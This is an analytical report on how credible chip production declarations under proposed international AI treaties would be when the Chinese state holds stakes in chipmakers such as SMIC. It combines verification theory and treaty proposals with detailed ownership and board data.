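# Credibility of chip production declarations when the state owns the chipmakers

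## Chip production declarations and why ownership matters

A chip production declaration is a formal statement in which a country tells its treaty partners how many advanced computer chips its factories make, or could make. No agreement in force requires one, but researchers who draft possible treaties on artificial intelligence rely heavily on chip counts. They do so because the most capable AI systems need thousands of specialized chips, which, unlike algorithms or data, are physical objects that can be counted. A treaty that limits what countries do with AI chips works only if its members know roughly how many exist.

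In China, a national investment fund, local governments and other public bodies own shares in the companies that make the country's advanced chips, so the state would be declaring the output of companies it partly owns. One argument is that such a declaration deserves less belief than one based on reports from private firms, which a government can compel to report and punish for lying. This argument depends on several premises about who controls the factories, who counts the chips, what outsiders can check and who bears the consequences of a false figure, and each could be wrong.

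### From wafer to AI chip

A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that usually measure 300 millimeters across. Over several months, machines deposit, pattern and etch many layers on each wafer. A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The usual measure of a fab's activity is wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production in a given period. Manufacturing processes come in generations with labels such as "seven-nanometer" and "five-nanometer". A smaller number roughly means more transistors in the same area, though the label no longer matches any dimension on the chip.

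An AI chip combines a logic die with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The logic die does the arithmetic, mostly multiplication of large matrices, and an advanced process lets designers fit more arithmetic units onto it and run them on less power. HBM consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic die, and it supplies data fast enough that the arithmetic units don't sit idle. A packaging plant joins the two. Finished AI chips are fairly easy to recognize by their large HBM capacity and specialized matrix units, which a smartphone processor lacks even though it may come off the same production line. An inspector can't check for these features from a wafer count alone.

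Very few companies worldwide can do this work. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate HBM. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading fabs depend on.

A useful declaration would list the sites where a country makes advanced logic and HBM, along with each site's process generation, wafer starts, and output of finished chips. The number of finished chips can't be calculated from wafer starts alone, because some dies on every wafer are defective. The company that runs the fab knows the yield, the share of dies that work, far better than anyone else.

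Suppose a hypothetical fab starts 10,000 wafers of AI logic a month, and 60 very large dies fit on each wafer. The fab makes 300,000 usable dies a month if half of them work, but only 180,000 if 30 percent work. A company whose true yield is 50 percent could therefore report every wafer honestly, claim a 30 percent yield, and hide 120,000 usable dies a month.

### Production figures in the treaty proposals

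The most demanding of the recent proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave production, and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility.

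That last limit shows how accurate the production figures would have to be. In the invented fab above, one wafer at 50 percent yield gives 30 working dies. If each went into a chip as powerful as an H100, a single undeclared wafer would supply almost twice the permitted number. A thousand hidden chips, at an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 29 days.

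Under the MIRI plan, tracking would begin at the fabs. Scher and colleagues rely on the concentrated supply chain to follow new chips, and they aim to stop anyone from smuggling chips out of the monitored system. To find chips that already exist, they propose mandatory reporting alongside intelligence gathering, monitoring of power consumption, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. They reject a voluntary scheme, arguing that Beijing and Washington would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also propose export controls on the inputs to chip manufacturing.

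The proposal's main text does not distinguish between state-owned and private fabs. It lists covert, state-backed projects inside member countries among the main threats to the agreement, so it does not treat a government's word as sufficient. But its tracking relies on a supply chain concentrated in a handful of companies outside China, and would get harder if China built a second chain at home.

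Two reports from July 2025 deal with verification in general, meaning how to establish whether a state keeps to an agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that a verifier must confirm both that the *declared* uses of large-scale computing (thousands of AI chips running for months) comply with the rules and that there are no *undeclared* uses, in either known or hidden data centers.

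Production figures bear on the second task, through a simple balance. If *P* is the number of AI chips a country has made, *M* the number it has imported, *X* the number it has exported, *S* the number it has scrapped and *L* the number that inspectors have located, then the number still missing is

*H* = *P* + *M* − *X* − *S* − *L*.

Any chip left out of *P* is also left out of *H*, so a country that understates its production by 50,000 chips can hide that many while its accounts still balance.

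Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence for verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached from outside, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All six concern chips and the people who work with them, and the stated aim is a system that works even against a state determined to conceal a violation. Baker and colleagues also consider how to protect whistleblowers from suppression by the state, and they note that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. These points matter a good deal for state-owned fabs, where the employer belongs to the state that might suppress whistleblowers and may share its interests.

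*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls a state that tries to show that it complies the Prover, and a state that weighs all the available evidence the Verifier. The report concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on the computations inside data centers but could do so after about five years of serious effort. It also says that strict control of even one stage of the AI supply chain can be useful, which makes fabs a possible stage to govern but not a required one. Any production declaration would face a problem the report identifies, which is that negative claims are harder to prove than positive ones. A government can show inspectors the fabs on its list much more easily than it can show that no others exist.

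In this vocabulary, the Prover is a single actor. That is a sensible simplification for many purposes, since a treaty binds states rather than companies. But a production figure starts with a company and passes through a government office before any state signs it. The model leaves out whether the company is independent of that government, which may make a large difference to the figure.

Both 2025 reports can reasonably give ownership little weight to the extent that their methods work without trust in the declaration. Neither set of methods is fully ready. Baker and colleagues expect that parties could get around the technical layers until there is substantial research progress, which leaves the personnel-based layers, whose effectiveness they call unclear. Until the methods are ready, a treaty would have to rely more on what states declare, and ownership would matter more.

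### Where diplomacy stands

Nothing that Washington and Beijing have announced in their talks on AI would create a duty to declare chips, fabs or wafer starts.

The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel during Xi Jinping's US state visit in September 2026. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had already held a first AI dialogue that month as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close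 communication*, 2026).

Chips were contentious throughout. American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents shortly before the visit but kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as then saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An international inspectorate with access to fabs would be hard to reconcile with that position.

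The next exchange was due in November. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it, who would staff the incident channel, or what would count as a reportable event. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the main result on AI was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of his remarks, mentions neither a separate session of the dialogue nor any count of chips. Trump also told NBC that both sides wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to the aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders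 Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It remains unclear whether the November exchange itself took place.

Ng (2026) reported from the summit, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that export controls were still in dispute. Three days before the meeting, the United States had again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

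Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy under license, because China was trying to build its own. The foreign designer and foreign fab of an imported chip both have records that a verifier could ask to see, but when a Chinese fab makes a chip for a Chinese customer, the production records stay in China. As domestic chips replace imports, the balance above depends more on *P*, for which the Chinese declaration would be the main source.

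### The companies and the chain of reporting

Four organizations come up often in accounts of that domestic production. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, is China's state-backed chip investment fund and has raised money in three phases since 2014. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), in Shanghai, is China's largest contract manufacturer of logic chips. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), in Hefei, is its leading maker of DRAM, the kind of memory used in HBM stacks. Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company, designs the Ascend line of AI chips and has links to several fabs. Public bodies hold stakes of varying size in SMIC, CXMT and some of the Huawei-linked fabs, but a stake does not necessarily give them control.

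Under a treaty, a production figure from one of these plants would start with the operator, the company that runs the fab and holds the original wafer counts, yield data and shipping documents. The operator would report to a national authority, a government office that collects and checks such reports and passes them on. The declarant, normally the state itself, would sign the resulting declaration and answer for it under the agreement. An inspectorate, either an international body or a team from another country, would then check the declaration.

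Even where every fab is private, the state occupies two of these positions, since the national authority is an arm of the government that signs. Private ownership separates the operator from everyone after it. This separation may make a false declaration much harder, because the company has its own shareholders and auditors, its managers face penalties for filing a false report, and a government that wanted a false national figure would have to bring outsiders into the secret. But the protection may be weaker than this suggests, since a private chipmaker can have its own reasons to understate output, and a government can pressure a company in which it owns no shares.

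Public ownership could weaken or remove the break. An owner can appoint the managers who compile the figures, and a fine on a state-owned company moves money from one public account to another. Common ownership could also weaken a useful cross-check. The number of HBM stacks a country makes should be consistent with the number of AI logic dies, but two companies with the same owner can agree on figures that are consistent. However, a government that owns a fab may be able to access its records more easily than a regulator could, so its figures might be more accurate if it wanted them to be.

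When the state owns the chipmakers, the inspectorate is the only party involved that the state doesn't own or run. How much less is a declaration worth when the same state controls the operator, the national authority and the declarant?

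## What makes a declaration credible

A declaration's credibility is how far it should change a careful reader's estimate of the facts. Suppose a treaty partner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a country makes more chips than the treaty allows. A declaration that gives the partner good reason to lower that estimate to 5 percent is highly credible. One that gives no good reason to change the estimate has no credibility, even if every number in it is correct.

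A declaration's credibility is separate from its truth. An honest government may have no way to show that it is honest, and a skillful forgery may deserve belief until someone finds the flaw. Precision doesn't make a declaration credible either. A figure of 41,327 wafer starts is more precise than "about 40,000" but no more credible for that reason, because anyone can invent the extra digits.

Incomplete declarations have probably caused the most trouble in practice. Harack and colleagues write that verifiers should check whether declarations are "correct and complete", and a country can report four fabs accurately while leaving out a fifth. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how international nuclear inspectors originally concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear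 weapons despite the inspections.

Omissions would matter most when a country joins an AI agreement. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect most existing chips to come under monitoring through states' entry declarations, with detection methods reserved for chips that stay hidden. As the computing power needed for a violation falls, they expect detection to fail before other forms of control. Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A country that left several thousand chips out of its entry declaration might never face a physical check on them.

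### When words cost nothing

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener can't verify. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the idea with a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who doesn't. The employer has one demanding job and one easy job. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

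A government under a production limit will report compliance whether or not it complies, since admitting a violation would bring penalties. The declaration alone therefore gives a treaty partner no reason to revise its estimate of how likely the government is to be complying.

Farrell and Rabin reject the view that cheap talk is always worthless, because speakers and listeners often share some interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models communication when those interests only partly overlap. In the model, the better-informed party reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

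An invented example shows how coarse the ranges can get. Suppose a country makes between 0 and 100,000 AI chips a month, and its partner considers every value equally likely. The country always wants the partner to believe a figure 10,000 below the truth, and it dislikes errors above and below that figure equally. It doesn't want to look much smaller than that, perhaps because visible capacity gives it weight in negotiations. It can't credibly report an exact number, because the partner would correct for the bias and the country would then understate further.

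It can, however, credibly say whether its output is above or below 70,000. The partner assumes 35,000, the average of that range, if it hears "below", and 85,000 if it hears "above". A country that makes exactly 70,000 would like the partner to believe 60,000, which is equally far from both estimates. A country that makes more or less than 70,000 does better by telling the truth. No finer division is credible under these assumptions. If the country wanted to understate its output by 25,000 or more, even this two-way message would not be credible.

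Treaties try to improve on this by making lying riskier or more difficult. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models the range between cheap talk and settings where people can withhold information but cannot lie. Within that range, a liar risks a penalty after a random audit, or has to spend time and money falsifying the accounts. Almost everyone in the model still exaggerates, but the listener expects this and corrects for it, and reports approach the truth as the penalties or effort involved in lying increase. The correction is a problem for an honest government, because partners who expect it to understate production will adjust even a truthful figure upward and overestimate how many chips it makes.

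*Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of the political scientist's work, recounts a related distinction he drew in 1970 between signals, which an actor can send easily, and indices, which are too difficult or too integral to the actor to fake. A signed production figure is a signal, while a fab's electricity use and chemical purchases are closer to indices, provided someone other than the fab's owner measures them.

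### What a check adds

Checks make a declaration credible to the extent that violators fail them more often than compliers do. For example, a treaty partner might put the chance of a violation at 20 percent before reading a declaration. In this example, compliers and violators both report compliance, but compliers always pass the check, while violators pass it half the time.

Out of 100 such countries, the 80 that comply all pass, and so do 10 of the 20 violators. Of the 90 reports that pass, 10 are false, so the chance of a violation after a pass is 11 percent. If false reports pass 95 percent of the time, 19 of the 99 passing reports are false. The partner then learns almost nothing from a pass, because the chance of a violation only falls from 20 percent to 19 percent.

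More generally, if *q* is the chance of a violation beforehand and *s* is the chance that a false report survives, then

chance of violation after a clean report = *qs* / (*qs* + 1 − *q*).

When *s* is 1, the result is simply *q*, as with pure cheap talk. *vVote* (2014), a paper on a verifiable voting system, applies the same formula to the chance of election fraud after a sample of ballots has passed inspection. Nobody knows the chance of fraud beforehand in that case either, so the analysis asks how much the answer depends on it. The same exercise for the invented treaty gives these results:

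| Chance of violation beforehand | After one check that false reports survive 95% of the time | After one check that they survive 50% of the time | After two independent checks that they each survive 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 20% | 19% | 11% | 6% |
| 50% | 49% | 33% | 20% |

The weak check makes little difference in any row. After the stronger check, a deeply suspicious partner still puts the chance of a violation at one in three.

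In the middle row, a second independent check lowers the chance from 11 percent to about 6 percent, because a false report now has to pass both checks, which happens a quarter of the time. But if both checkers work for the same owner, and the owner tells them to accept the same false figure, every false report that passes the first check also passes the second. The chance then stays at 11 percent, no matter how many such checkers sign the report.

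Harack and colleagues explicitly state the same assumption of independence. If a cheat has a 20 percent chance of beating one mechanism and a 5 percent chance of beating another, and the two are fully independent, the chance of beating both is 1 percent. If anyone who can beat the stronger mechanism can also beat the weaker one, the chance of beating both is 5 percent.

Agreement between checks can be a bad sign. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates how far unanimous witnesses at a police line-up should raise confidence that a suspect is guilty. The calculation starts from even odds and assumes a 1 percent chance that the line-up is biased, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time whether or not the suspect is guilty. Under those assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95 percent.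 Beyond a certain point, each extra witness who agrees lowers that probability, because honest witnesses make mistakes and perfect agreement suggests that the procedure is flawed.

Something similar could happen with fab records. Suppose the partner again starts with a 20 percent estimate that the state is violating, and that a violator has a 10 percent chance of having rigged every domestic check in advance. A violator that hasn't rigged them passes each check half the time. A complier passes each one 90 percent of the time, since counters fail and clerks mistype. The partner's estimate falls to about 5 percent after five or six clean checks, then rises to 17 percent after 20 in a row. A complier would have only about a one-in-eight chance of passing all 20, so a few innocent discrepancies would be more reassuring than a perfect record.

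Nobody has real values for any of these probabilities. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) includes a model of an arms inspection that assesses whether the host country is cheating, and some of its inputs are somewhat arbitrary for lack of data. The model also separates cheating by method. This would make sense for chips too, because a false yield figure and a hidden fab would have very different chances of going undetected in an inspection. The arithmetic is mainly useful for showing which assumptions, such as independence, matter a lot.

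### The argument from ownership

The case against declarations by states that own their chipmakers has four premises:

1. The state controls the companies that make its advanced chips.
2. It can therefore make their records agree with its declaration.
3. The domestic bodies that check those records are not independent of it.
4. It will not punish misreporting that serves its interests.

If all four hold, the argument goes, the state's declarations deserve less belief than declarations built on private firms' mandatory reports.

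State control of the companies and their records would make a false figure more likely to survive, because an inspector who compared the declaration with the fab's books would find that they matched. If domestic checkers aren't independent, adding more of them wouldn't help. And if the state doesn't punish false reports that suit it, managers have less to fear from filing them. The argument doesn't assume that the state wants to break the treaty. The 20 percent already includes that possibility.

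The conclusion compares state-owned chipmakers with private ones, however, so the premises must be true of state-owned chipmakers and less true of private ones. This condition is hard to meet for the premises about domestic checks and punishment, because the same regulators, customs officers and courts would deal with a private fab in the same country.

The size of the difference also depends on what outsiders can check. The 11 and 19 percent figures above are based on false reports surviving domestic checks 50 percent of the time with private fabs and 95 percent of the time with state-owned ones. If an inspectorate also independently catches nine in ten false reports, the 11 and 19 percent figures fall to about 1.2 and 2.3 percent, and the gap shrinks from eight percentage points to about one. A partner with inspectors that good could reasonably ignore ownership, at least for the sites they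 can reach.

### Objections

A declaration can be useful even when the chipmakers aren't privately owned. Every treaty declaration is made by a state, and some cover things the state itself owns. Under nuclear nonproliferation agreements, as Baker describes, governments report all the nuclear material in their territory. In some of their arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) also reported the number, types and locations of nuclear weapons they owned. The strongest verification systems in Baker's review had no known major failures, though they faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. Private ownership also doesn't prevent a false declaration, since a government that receives honest figures from private firms can change the total before it signs.

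If inspectors see only national totals, a government can misreport chip production without falsifying any company's books. If they can also see company records, they could find a mismatch between those records and an altered total, and company staff who knew the real figure could expose it. A state that controls the company can prevent the mismatch by having the company's records changed to match the false total.

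The arms-control record also owes a good deal to satellites and on-site inspections, which let each side check the other's weapons declarations. Such checks are harder to carry out at fabs. For AI computations, Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors rerun declared workloads to confirm that the declarations are accurate, but inspectors can't rerun a month of production at a fab.

Another objection is that ownership makes little difference to a government's control over chipmakers, because it can also order or persuade private firms to collude. According to Harack and colleagues, a state can defeat a whistleblower program by hiding violations from the people in the program, making sure that those who do know are loyal, or privately threatening them and their families. A state could do most of this to the employees of a private company too.

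Private firms can also mislead without prompting. Harack and colleagues expect AI companies to resist verification by lobbying, moving their supply chains and adjusting technical standards to change what the rules cover. They point out that Nvidia designed several new chips for the Chinese market after the US restricted its sales there. Nvidia was responding to a rule, not filing a false report, but its response shows why a firm's figures don't count as an independent check merely because the firm is private.

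Still, every firm whose records could expose the lie has to collude. Suppose that a false national figure needs the silence of three private companies, and that each has an 80 percent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, all three stay silent only 51 percent of the time, which is close to the stronger check in the example above. A state that already directs all three needs only one decision. But private ownership loses most of this advantage if a single government threat would silence all three companies. Where that is likely, declarations from private and state-owned fabs may be about equally credible.

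A state can enforce compliance more easily when it owns the chipmakers, and this objection could reverse the conclusion. A government that wants to keep a treaty can demand production data from its own companies and replace managers who hide output, without having to build a case against a private firm. This only partly weakens the premise about punishment. That premise covers misreporting that serves the state, and a government that values the treaty may think little misreporting does so.

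Easier enforcement would mainly lower the chance of a violation before the report is taken into account. If state ownership cut that chance from 20 to 10 percent, the chance of a violation after a clean report would be just under 10 percent, even if 95 percent of false reports went undetected. That is lower than the 11 percent for the private fabs, despite the much weaker check. The declaration itself would still be less credible, because it would barely change the partner's estimate, but the partner would have less to worry about.

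State ownership could make a declaration more or less credible, depending on who is likely to cheat. A government with direct power over a chipmaker's managers may well be a better guarantor if the main risk is that the company hides output for its own commercial reasons. But that power also makes it easier for the government to hide a secret program of its own, if that is the main risk.

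## Who owns and controls SMIC, CXMT and the Huawei-linked fabs

Public bodies hold at least 23 percent of SMIC and probably more than half of the subsidiary that runs its most advanced process, but no single public body has a majority of either. SMIC's shareholder records therefore support a more limited claim than the premise of the argument from ownership, which is that the state controls the companies that make its advanced chips. CXMT's largest shareholder has about a fifth of that company, and the evidence on the fabs linked to Huawei is thin.

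To produce a false declaration, the state would need someone who can get a fab's managers to change the wafer counts and yield data and keep quiet about it. This doesn't require full legal control. A shareholder with 10 percent might manage it if the managers owe their jobs to that shareholder, while one with 60 percent that only collects dividends might not.

### Routes to control

Shares carry votes at general meetings, where shareholders elect directors and approve major changes. Board seats probably matter more for production declarations, since directors can see internal figures and choose the executives who compile them.

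The Communist Party gives the state a means of control that doesn't depend on shares. Chinese company law requires companies, including private ones, to provide the conditions for Party organizations to operate, and it gives those organizations a leading role in state-funded companies. SMIC's listed parent is registered in the Cayman Islands, so the law applies directly only to its mainland subsidiaries.

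Lenders and customers have influence too. A state bank can decline to renew a loan, and a government can steer orders toward or away from a fab. Their influence depends on how much the company needs the money or the orders.

Private chipmakers also have Party organizations, state loans and state customers. These ties may help show that the state controls SMIC, but they are much weaker evidence that SMIC's figures are less credible than a private Chinese company's. That comparison depends mainly on the state's shares and board seats, and on the Party's stronger formal role in state-funded companies.

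### The Big Fund

The Big Fund is three separate companies, one for each phase of fundraising. SMIC (2025) lists the size of the main stakes in each phase in a stock exchange filing, which shows that the fund's own ownership is quite dispersed:

| Phase | Year founded | Capital (billion yuan) | Number of shareholders | Largest single stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 138.7 | 16 | 36.47% |
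| II | 2019 | 204.2 | 28 | 11.02% |
| III | 2024 | 344 | 19 | 17.44% |

The finance ministry is the largest shareholder of phase III, and large state banks supplied part of the rest of the capital. This split ownership doesn't make the fund private, but it means that "the state" is already a group of investors before the fund buys shares in any chipmaker.

The fund holds minority stakes in SMIC and its subsidiaries. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reported that the fund repeatedly sold shares in listed chip companies in early 2026, as its earlier phases entered the period in which they cash out. Ordinary investment funds do the same, but an executive at GigaDevice, a chip designer whose shares the fund had sold in an earlier round, told the South China Morning Post that the fund's decisions had more to do with the state's plan for the whole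 sector.

The state also has trouble controlling its own fund. Corruption cases have brought down several of the fund's executives since 2022. A government that relies on such people to supervise a chipmaker may get poor information, even if it wants an accurate production figure.

### SMIC's shareholders

The newest ownership figures for SMIC are in SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026). Its largest disclosed owner is China Information and Communication Technology Group (CICT), a state-owned telecommunications equipment group. The public holders identifiable on June 30, 2026 were:

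| Holder | Percentage of all SMIC shares | Where the shares are listed |
|---|---|---|
| CICT | 13.50% | 12.65% in Hong Kong, 0.85% in Shanghai |
| Big Fund I | 6.80% | 4.17% in Shanghai, 2.63% in Hong Kong |
| Big Fund II | 1.49% | Shanghai |
| Beijing E-Town, a Beijing investment company | 0.75% | Shanghai |
| Guoxin Investment | 0.51% | Shanghai |
| Two other Beijing investment companies | 0.29% | Shanghai |
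| Total | 23.3% | |

The total is a minimum because some smaller owners could also be public bodies. A custodian, HKSCC Nominees, is the registered holder of another 55 percent of SMIC on behalf of many investors, and owners with less than 5 percent generally don't have to identify themselves.

Reports of these stakes are easy to misread because a percentage may refer to SMIC's Hong Kong shares, its Shanghai shares or the whole company. About 6.0 billion shares trade in Hong Kong and 2.5 billion in Shanghai, all with the same rights. CICT holds 18 percent of the Hong Kong shares but 13.5 percent of the company. Big Fund I holds 14 percent of the Shanghai shares but less than 7 percent of the company.

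A 23 percent stake can't win a vote by itself if every shareholder votes. At a hypothetical turnout of 60 percent of the shares, it would amount to 39 percent of the votes. CICT can also call an extraordinary general meeting on its own, since SMIC's rules require 10 percent of the voting rights. The first two phases of the Big Fund together hold 8.3 percent, just below that threshold.

The Big Fund's two phases act much like one shareholder. They have four directors in common, and the same company, Sino IC Capital, manages both. There is less evidence that the Big Fund and CICT act together. SMIC says it knows of no connection between its leading shareholders beyond those it lists, and it lists none between these two. The state could presumably coordinate them, but that is an inference from who owns them.

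### The fund's sales in 2026

Big Fund I sold a large part of its SMIC stake in the first half of 2026 but still ended June with more shares than it had in January. Its Hong Kong holding fell 41 percent, from 382.9 million shares to 225.0 million. In June, the fund received 357.3 million new Shanghai shares in exchange for its stake in a SMIC subsidiary in Beijing.

The notices that etnet, a Hong Kong financial data service, has collected appear to show a steadier decline, from 9.25 percent in late December to 7.99 percent in May and 6.80 percent in June. The first two figures include the 357.3 million shares, which SMIC had agreed to issue but hadn't issued yet. Without those shares, the fund owned about 4.8 percent in December and 3.5 percent in May.

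Other public shareholders also traded in the same six months. CICT's Hong Kong subsidiary reduced its holding by 42 million shares, while Guoxin Investment added 39 million. A sale by one public body is therefore weak evidence that the state as a whole is giving up its investment.

### Directors, lenders and customers

SMIC has nine directors: an executive chairman, four non-executives and four independents. All four non-executives come from the two largest public shareholders:

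- Chen Shanzhi is a vice general manager of CICT.
- Lu Guoqing was CICT's chairman and Party secretary until March 2025.
- Yang Lumin is president of Sino IC Capital and deputy secretary of its Party committee.
- Huang Dengshan is a vice president of all three phases of the Big Fund and spent 25 years at the finance ministry before that.

SMIC's chairman, Liu Xunfeng, was previously chairman and Party secretary of Shanghai Huayi, a state-owned chemical group. If he sided with the four non-executive directors, together they would have a majority of the board. His career suggests that he is used to receiving requests from ministries, but it doesn't prove that he would side with the non-executives.

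Yang and Huang's presence on the board is the best evidence for the first premise at SMIC, and considerably stronger than the shareholdings. They were directors when Big Fund I owned less than 5 percent of the company, and they were still directors in August, after the sales and the new shares. Measured by the fund's percentage, the state's influence would have appeared to fall by about a quarter and then almost double within six months, although both directors stayed throughout.

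Yang also sits on the board of Yangtze Memory Technologies, which makes flash memory. One public investor can therefore see internal information from both a logic company and a memory company, and this overlap could weaken a cross-check between logic dies and memory stacks.

However, SMIC's large shareholders have promised not to interfere in its management beyond their authority, and to keep its staff, finances and business separate from those of their other companies. SMIC's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction* (2025), a filing on the Beijing deal, records that Yang and Huang abstained from the board's vote because the Big Fund was a seller. The sellers also had to abstain from the shareholder vote.

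These rules restrict real abuses, but they exist to stop large shareholders from enriching themselves at the expense of small ones. An understated wafer count would not obviously harm small shareholders, so rules about conflicts of interest would probably not expose it. The government could also make a request directly to managers, without going through a shareholder.

Lenders seem to have less influence. SMIC had $14.0 billion in bank loans at the end of June, with about $5.2 billion of debt due within a year. Its cash and deposits nearly covered all its debt, leaving net debt of $162 million. Even if state banks made most of the loans, a threat to call them in wouldn't immediately endanger the company, though it might slow construction of new fabs.

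The state's influence over SMIC through its customers is harder to judge. Customers in China supplied 89.6 percent of SMIC's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 84.2 percent a year earlier, so the government can influence SMIC if it can influence Chinese buyers. But CICT, SMIC's largest state-owned shareholder, is a minor customer. Its subsidiary Datang Holdings and related companies bought $11 million of goods and services from SMIC in those six months, or 0.2 percent of SMIC's revenue.

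### The Beijing deal

In June 2026, SMIC completed its purchase of the 49 percent of SMIC North that it didn't already own. SMIC's Beijing arm and two local investment companies founded the Beijing subsidiary in 2013, according to Yicai's *SMIC Gets First Regulatory Nod for Largest M&A* (2026). SMIC paid with 547.2 million new shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan. Big Fund I had owned 32 percent of the subsidiary, and four Beijing investors had owned 17 percent.

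Cao (2026) reported in *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record Star Market buyout* that the deal gave the fund that rank. The ranking appears to count the custodian as the largest shareholder. Among shareholders with disclosed stakes of 5 percent or more, the fund ranks second, after CICT.

SMIC North mainly uses older processes, from 28 to 65 nanometers, so the deal has little direct bearing on a count of AI chips. It is useful mostly because it shows how a common way of measuring state ownership can mislead. That method multiplies the stakes along each chain of companies. Before the deal, public bodies directly owned about 40 percent of SMIC North and around 21 percent of the parent, which owned 51 percent of it. Their combined economic interest was therefore about 51 percent:

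0.40 + (0.51 × 0.21) ≈ 0.51.

After the deal, SMIC owned all of SMIC North and public bodies owned about 23 percent of SMIC, so their interest in the subsidiary had dropped to about 23 percent. By this measure, the state gave up more than half of its share in the plant. It probably did not give up half of its influence, since the same public investors now hold shares in the company that runs the plant. The measure is much more useful for working out who would receive the profits than who could change the records.

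One of the Beijing sellers, Beijing Semiconductor Manufacturing and Equipment Equity Investment Center, received 100.5 million SMIC shares, or 1.17 percent. SMIC classifies it as a non-state holder, and the 23.3 percent total above excludes its shares. But it is a limited partnership, in which one partner can make the decisions while others supply most of the money, so the classification alone doesn't show whose money it is. If the money is public, SMIC's identifiable public stake rises to 24.5 percent.

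The deal also needed approval from the authorities that supervise state-owned assets. This requirement gives the government a veto over some large transactions even where its shareholding is small.

### The subsidiary that makes the advanced chips

A production declaration for AI chips would depend far more on SMIC South, in Shanghai. Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) identifies it as the subsidiary that runs SMIC's seven-nanometer process. Public funds own a much larger share of it than of the parent company.

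Under an agreement of December 2025, SMIC and its partners are putting another $7.8 billion into SMIC South. Zhitong Finance (2025) named most of the owners, and SMIC's filing has the full set of percentages:

| Owner of SMIC South | Before the agreement | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 38.5% | 41.6% |
| Big Fund I | 14.6% | 9.4% |
| Big Fund II | 23.1% | 14.9% |
| Big Fund III | none | 8.4% |
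| Shanghai IC Fund | 12.3% | 7.9% |
| Shanghai IC Fund II | 11.5% | 11.3% |
| Taixin Dingji | none | 5.5% |
| Pilot Integrated Circuit Fund | none | 1.1% |

The three phases of the Big Fund will together hold 32.6 percent, and the two Shanghai IC funds 19.2 percent. If the Shanghai funds count as public, public funds will hold a majority of 51.8 percent. TrendForce's *Over CNY 10 Billion is Poured into China’s Integrated Circuit Sector* (2025) calls the second Shanghai fund state-backed, and the Big Fund owned about a tenth of the first in 2020. Trivium China says the new money comes from SMIC, the Big Fund and various state-backed funds in Shanghai. If that also covers the last two owners in the table, the public funds' share is 58.4 percent.

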